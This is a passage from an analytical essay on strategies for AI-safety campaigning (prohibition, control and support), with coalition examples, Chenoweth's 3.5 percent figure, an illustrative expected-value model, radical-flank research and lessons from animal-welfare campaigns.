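Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined her union in pushing for child safety than if it pushed alone. This is a sensible answer to Olson, because organisations that already have members can combine their influence without recruiting millions of strangers.

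The coalition has found it harder to turn agreement into votes. The Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, about as much as Leading the Future spent just to oppose Alex Bores. As a charity, the institute cannot endorse candidates, so its advertisements could raise concern about AI but could not tell people whom to vote for. It is hard to point to a law that exists because of the declaration.

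Opponents also organised. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have dismissed the institute's work as "AI doomerism" that would help China.

Humans First, a related group, shows how quickly a cross-party campaign can break up. In March it held a meeting in a New York church hall with Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement. During the meeting, the White House adviser David Sacks attacked the group online as "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. A month later, the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

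The new identity may have been reasonable, because Republicans controlled the White House and conservatives are more likely to listen to other conservatives. But it gave up what made the group unusual. The group's conservative connections also had not been enough to get a vote on an AI bill in Florida, where members went to the House speaker's office to demand one. Spitfire News reported that the state senate had passed the bill but the speaker would not bring it to a vote. The bill's opponents included people who disliked age checks and digital identity cards, so a measure to protect children still divided people who distrust technology companies.

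By contrast, Encode, a small advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded at 15, is credited with two landmark state laws (Qureshi, 2026). It didn't need millions of people to march. A few persistent advocates who know a bill well can sometimes achieve more than a long petition, especially when polls have already shown lawmakers that the public is sympathetic.

Some of the people behind the declaration now also work through organisations. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 groups. Two of its five areas of work are creating demand and incentives for better AI, and designing systems that are safe, open and fair. These aims are much closer to the support strategy than most of the 33 principles are. They also suit an alliance of organisations, because a foundation can fund a product and a large member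 can agree to buy it.

### Would 3.5 percent of the population be enough?

Campaigners often hope that a movement can win once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with Maria Stephan for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population actively took part at its peak.

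In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people. In Britain it is about 2.4 million, roughly 8,000 times as many as joined the London AI march in February 2026. The figure covers only people taking part in person at the same time, so signatures don't count.

Even a movement that large could not rely on the figure. Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, and a campaign for an AI law has a quite different goal. The figure also doesn't show that the crowds caused the victories. People may be more willing to join when a government already looks weak, so a large crowd may partly be a sign that the campaign is about to win. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth identified two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and warned against treating the figure as a fixed rule.

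Large protests can bring down governments, but they may not work the same way on AI companies. When millions of people are in the streets, some of them are friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, who may start to refuse orders. An AI company depends instead on engineers, investors, electricity and chips. Google's experience with Project Maven suggests that a few hundred engineers refusing to work could matter more than a million marchers. Protests in one country, however large, also cannot stop a developer in another.

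The 3.5 percent figure is more useful as a reminder of how much easier it is to reach a critical mass locally. In a county of 40,000, that is 1,400 people, more than enough to fill a planning hearing. They can see one another, they know when the decision will be made, and each has a noticeable effect on it. This may partly explain why campaigns against data centres have won so often while national campaigns on AI have struggled.

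National campaigns have sometimes reached such numbers. Organisers estimated that 20 million Americans, about a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. By the end of the year the country had an Environmental Protection Agency and a much stronger Clean Air Act, although politicians had started to work on pollution before then. Olson's model would predict a poor turnout because clean air is a public good, but many people could take part with little effort at their own school or college, among people they knew. The unions and churches that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration could offer their members a similar way to take part, but would have to ask them to do more than agree.

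## When does each strategy work best, and do they help one another?

Campaigners who want more than a signature from their supporters have to choose what to ask for, and the choice depends mainly on what they believe about AI and the institutions that would have to deal with it.

| Question | Beliefs that favour prohibition | Beliefs that favour control | Beliefs that favour support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
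| How fast is AI improving? | Too fast for safety research, but slowly enough to negotiate a treaty first | Slowly enough for regulators to learn and update the rules | Slowly enough for people to build and install protection |
| Can people undo the harm? | The first serious failure may be permanent | Early failures are visible and survivable | Most harm builds up gradually from ordinary products |
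| Can anyone check compliance? | Inspectors can find almost every large computing site | Outsiders can test models and will hear about accidents | Few people have to comply, but funders can tell whether a product helps |
| Does AI favour attack or defence? | Attackers will stay ahead whatever defenders build | Limits on access can keep the worst tools from attackers | Defenders gain more from the same tools, or get them first |
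| Whom can the public trust? | Governments will enforce a ban fairly and lift it when they should | Regulators are competent, and companies mostly report honestly | Companies respond to money and reputation, so governments need little new power |

Very fast progress is bad for all three strategies, because treaties take years, regulators need staff and hospitals need time to install fixes. It favours whichever strategy can start soonest. That is often support, although a government can also act within days, as one did with the export controls of June 2026.

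People who distrust companies have a reason to prefer prohibition or control, while those who distrust governments have a reason to prefer support. People who distrust both have the hardest choice, and d/acc is largely an attempt to give them an option.

People can support different strategies for different kinds of AI. For example, someone could want a ban on superintelligence, liability for agents that break into computers, and subsidies for better recommendation systems.

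### A decision model

The numbers in this model are invented, and it is only an illustration of how such beliefs interact. Suppose safe progress is worth 10, an irreversible loss costs 1,000, and the chance of that loss is 2 percent. If campaigners support good uses of AI without changing the risk, the expected value is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 10 − 1,010 × 0.02 = −10.2

Zero here means no progress and no catastrophe, so a ban that was certain to hold would be better. But suppose the ban holds only half the time. When it fails, the risk rises to 3 percent, because careful developers obeyed it and reckless ones did not. The ban is then worth

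0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 1,010 × 0.03) = −10.15

Here the ban and support come out almost equal. The ban reduces the overall risk from 2 to 1.5 percent, a gain of 5.05, but it gives up the benefits of progress half the time, a loss of 5.

If a failed ban raises the risk to 5 percent instead, the ban is worth about −20.25. The overall risk is then 2.5 percent, higher than with no ban, so even someone who saw no benefit in AI should oppose the ban.

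Let r be the risk without a ban, h the chance that the ban holds, and s the risk if it fails. The ban is better than support when

(1 − h) × (10 − 1,010s) > 10 − 1,010r

In this model, if the starting risk is 2 percent and a failed ban would raise it to 3 percent, a ban needs about a 50 percent chance of holding to be worthwhile. If failure would raise the risk to 5 percent, it needs about a 75 percent chance. If failure would leave the risk unchanged, any chance of holding is enough. If the starting risk is below about 1 percent, even a perfect ban is a mistake, because the expected benefits of progress exceed the expected loss.

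Zero is too low a value for a ban that holds if it covers only superintelligence, since people would keep the AI they already have. If such a ban were worth 5 when it held, the first version would rise from −10.15 to −7.65 and clearly beat support.

Suppose a control option uses rules that reduce the benefits by a tenth and work half the time. If the rules work, the risk halves to 1 percent, and if they fail, it stays at 2 percent. Control is then worth about −6.1. But rules can create false confidence. If failed rules raised the risk to 3 percent, as the failed ban did, control would be worth −11.2, slightly less than support.

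The first calculation was hard on support, because protective technology is meant to reduce the risk. If it cuts the risk by a quarter, support does better than most of the alternatives:

| Option | Risk of irreversible loss | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support that leaves the risk unchanged | 2% | −10.2 |
| Support that builds useful protection | 1.5% | −5.15 |
| Ban that fails half the time | 0% or 3% | −10.15 |
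| The same ban, with worse failures | 0% or 5% | −20.25 |
| Control that fails half the time | 1% or 2% | −6.1 |
| The same control, with false confidence | 1% or 3% | −11.2 |
| Control and useful protection together | 0.75% or 1.5% | −2.4 |

The last row assumes that working rules halve whatever risk the protection leaves.

Small changes in the model's inputs can produce almost any ranking of these options, and nobody can measure those inputs well. People who study AI disagree about the risk by far more than the difference between 1 and 2 percent. The model also has governments choose only once, but real governments can change their rules as they learn more.

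A campaign group like PauseAI can only make one policy slightly more likely, so it also needs to know what its next dollar would change. That is hard to estimate even when the results are easy to count. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of evidence on campaigns for farm animals, cites estimates that a dollar spent campaigning for laying hens affects between 12 and 160 years of hens' lives.

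### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

The model leaves out the effect that one group's campaign can have on another's. If people think a ban on superintelligence is extreme, a group that only wants mandatory testing may look reasonable by comparison. Or people may decide that everyone who worries about AI is extreme. Sociologists call both *radical flank effects*, meaning changes in support for moderate groups caused by more radical ones.

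*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. In some versions the group wanted better conditions on farms, and in others it wanted people to stop eating animals. Its members either held peaceful marches or did things like blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

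People who had read about the radical tactics rated their support for the moderate group at an average of 5.25 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.01 for the others. The second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, involved climate groups and had 1,656 participants. Support for the moderate group was 73.15 on a 100-point scale after radical tactics and 69.31 after peaceful ones. Radical tactics also made people somewhat more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions.

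These differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. Radical tactics also lowered support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderates gained. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may have made the contrast stronger than it would be in real life.

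Some evidence also comes from a real protest in November 2022, when the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

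The protest may have caused this, but a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time. People who started following climate news because of the summit could have become more aware of one group and more favorable toward the other. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil also was not associated with greater support for climate policies, which both groups ultimately want.

The largest experiment found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax.

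Smaller studies have found mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American experiment with 455 people, the only effect was that radicals lost support. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt describes a British trial that used 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. People who read one became slightly more supportive of environmental policies but slightly less likely to call themselves environmentalists.

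The effect is probably real in some settings, but it is too small and unreliable to build a strategy on.

#### Would it work for AI?

In both of Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but a radical agenda made no clear difference. PauseAI combines an ambitious demand with ordinary marches and letters, so these results give little reason to expect it to make supporters of testing more popular. Sabotage or violence would be closer to the tactics that helped in the experiments, but it would hurt people and give opponents a way to discredit everyone who campaigns on AI safety.

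Moderate AI campaigners also have less need for extra public sympathy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters and found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Raising that share by a few percentage points would make little difference, because the main problem is that too few people act on their opinions.

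The radicals' main warning, existential risk, may not be the one that moves people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Radicals could still help moderates in negotiations. A company that fears a ban may accept mandatory testing to avoid one, and a politician can present a licensing law as the compromise. This works only if the company thinks a ban is possible. It can happen without the public liking either group more, so experiments on public opinion can't show whether it does.

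### How the strategies have combined in animal welfare

Animal campaigners have tried all three strategies. Some want to ban factory farming or slaughterhouses, others want binding standards for how farmers keep animals, and a third group promotes substitutes, such as plant-based meat and cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter.

Campaigns for better standards have the clearest results. Around 2000, some activists began asking companies for specific changes, mainly to stop buying eggs from caged hens. According to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), the share of hens living outside cages has since risen from 10 to 46 percent in the United States and from 42 to 64 percent in Europe. Coefficient Giving funds this movement, so it has a reason to present it favorably, but the shares come largely from government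 data.

Much of the leverage came from combining protest with negotiation. Aaron Ross, a co-founder of the Humane League, concluded that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming", and recommended putting on a suit and meeting executives. His organisation also holds protests, so an executive who refuses a meeting can expect protests. Different groups can also divide the work. The Humane League criticised the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media while the Good Food Institute, which promotes meat substitutes, celebrated Tyson's investment in a cultivated meat company.

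Promises from companies probably helped to produce laws. Animal Charity Evaluators thinks campaigns made it easier for American states to pass cage-free rules. A company that has already paid to change its suppliers has a reason to want its competitors to do the same. Such rules guarantee customers for farmers who meet the standard. California's Proposition 12, for example, bars the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in too little space, even if the farm is in another state. A pork company is still challenging it, but Neeley (2026), in *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*, reported that a court had dismissed most of the company's claims.

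AI rules could create demand in the same way. If a state allowed its hospitals to buy only independently tested models, developers would have a reason to make models that pass, and testing companies would have customers. Supporters of beneficial AI would then need to raise less money.

Protective technology and limits on AI can also give each other more time. Suppose defenders need 120 days to secure their systems against a new model, but attackers get a similar one after 90 days. A rule that delayed wider release by another 45 days would let the defenders finish. A verified slowdown or Buterin's soft pause could give them much longer. But the rule would achieve little if attackers could download an equally capable model from a country without such a rule.

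#### How far does the comparison go?

Animal campaigners found it easier to get promises than to get companies to keep them. By September 2025, companies had made more than 2,750 cage-free commitments and carried out about half. Of the 1,116 due by the end of that year, companies had reported fulfilling 175 and reported no progress on 643. An AI company's promise to test its models needs at least as much checking, because it is harder for an inspector to see whether a model has been tested than whether hens are in cages.

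Animal Charity Evaluators expect company campaigns to work best when a few large buyers compete on reputation, the demand is simple and easy to audit, and producers are too scattered to resist together. They expect these campaigns to work badly when the product is strategically important to a government. AI has large buyers, and some care about their reputations. But only a few companies make frontier models, governments see those models as strategic, and "safe" is much harder to audit than "cage-free". Campaigners could avoid the auditing problem by asking for something visible, such as an independent test report before each release.

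Partial success also helps less in AI. If half the companies that buy eggs keep their promises, roughly half the hens benefit, but a single developer can defeat a ban on superintelligence by ignoring it. The methods that worked for hens are therefore better suited to harms that add up across many products, such as biased hiring tools or insecure software.

### How the strategies get in one another's way

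Supporters of bans and rules sometimes worry that promising a technical solution will make people stop demanding limits. *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020) provides direct evidence for this in animal welfare. Harris asked 1,502 Americans to read one of four articles. Two were about new meat substitutes, one about ordinary plant-based food and one about traffic data.

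People who had read about the new substitutes were 0.17 points less opposed to animal farming on a 5-point scale. Harris measured opposition partly by asking participants whether they would support bans on factory farms and slaughterhouses. Reading about ordinary plant-based food had no such effect. One explanation is that people expected the new technology to solve the problem without their help, though the experiment could not confirm this. The effect was small, but it followed a single short article, and people hear about new technology all the time.

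Modest reforms may be less of a distraction. *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms* (Harris, Ladak and Mathur, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 1,520 people, in which reading about reforms did not significantly change participants' opposition to animal farming. If AI is similar, people who promise that better technology will arrive in time are the most likely to weaken the case for limits. They could reduce that risk by being clear about what the technology cannot do. For example, when Anthropic's partners announce how many software flaws AI has found, they could also mention the flaws that remain unrepaired.

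Bans can also stop technology that would reduce harm. Cultivated meat, for example, could replace some animal farming, but several American states have banned it. Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, found that even some ranchers opposed these bans. In the autumn of 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026).

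A broad ban on training AI could likewise block the next model that helps defenders. Lawmakers could exempt defensive work, but someone would then have to decide who may train such a model and supervise what they do with it, which is close to the strategy of controlling AI.

Polls can overstate support for a ban, as the animal movement's experience suggests. In earlier surveys, 39 to 43 percent of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses, which encouraged some activists to make bolder demands. When researchers showed 700 people arguments for and against the ban, only 7.9 percent supported it, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Support for banning superintelligence could also shrink once opponents start advertising, though probably by less, because most Americans eat meat and nobody yet uses superintelligence.

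Finally, the strategies compete for money and attention. A foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both air filters and lobbying, and a senator who sponsors one AI bill may not have time for another. The competition is limited because many resources are hard to shift from one strategy to another. An engineer who repairs open-source software might be a poor lobbyist, and a donor who pays for vaccine research might never pay for a protest. Competition is worst where the strategies need the same few people, such as experts who understand frontier models well enough to test them, advise a legislature or build defences.
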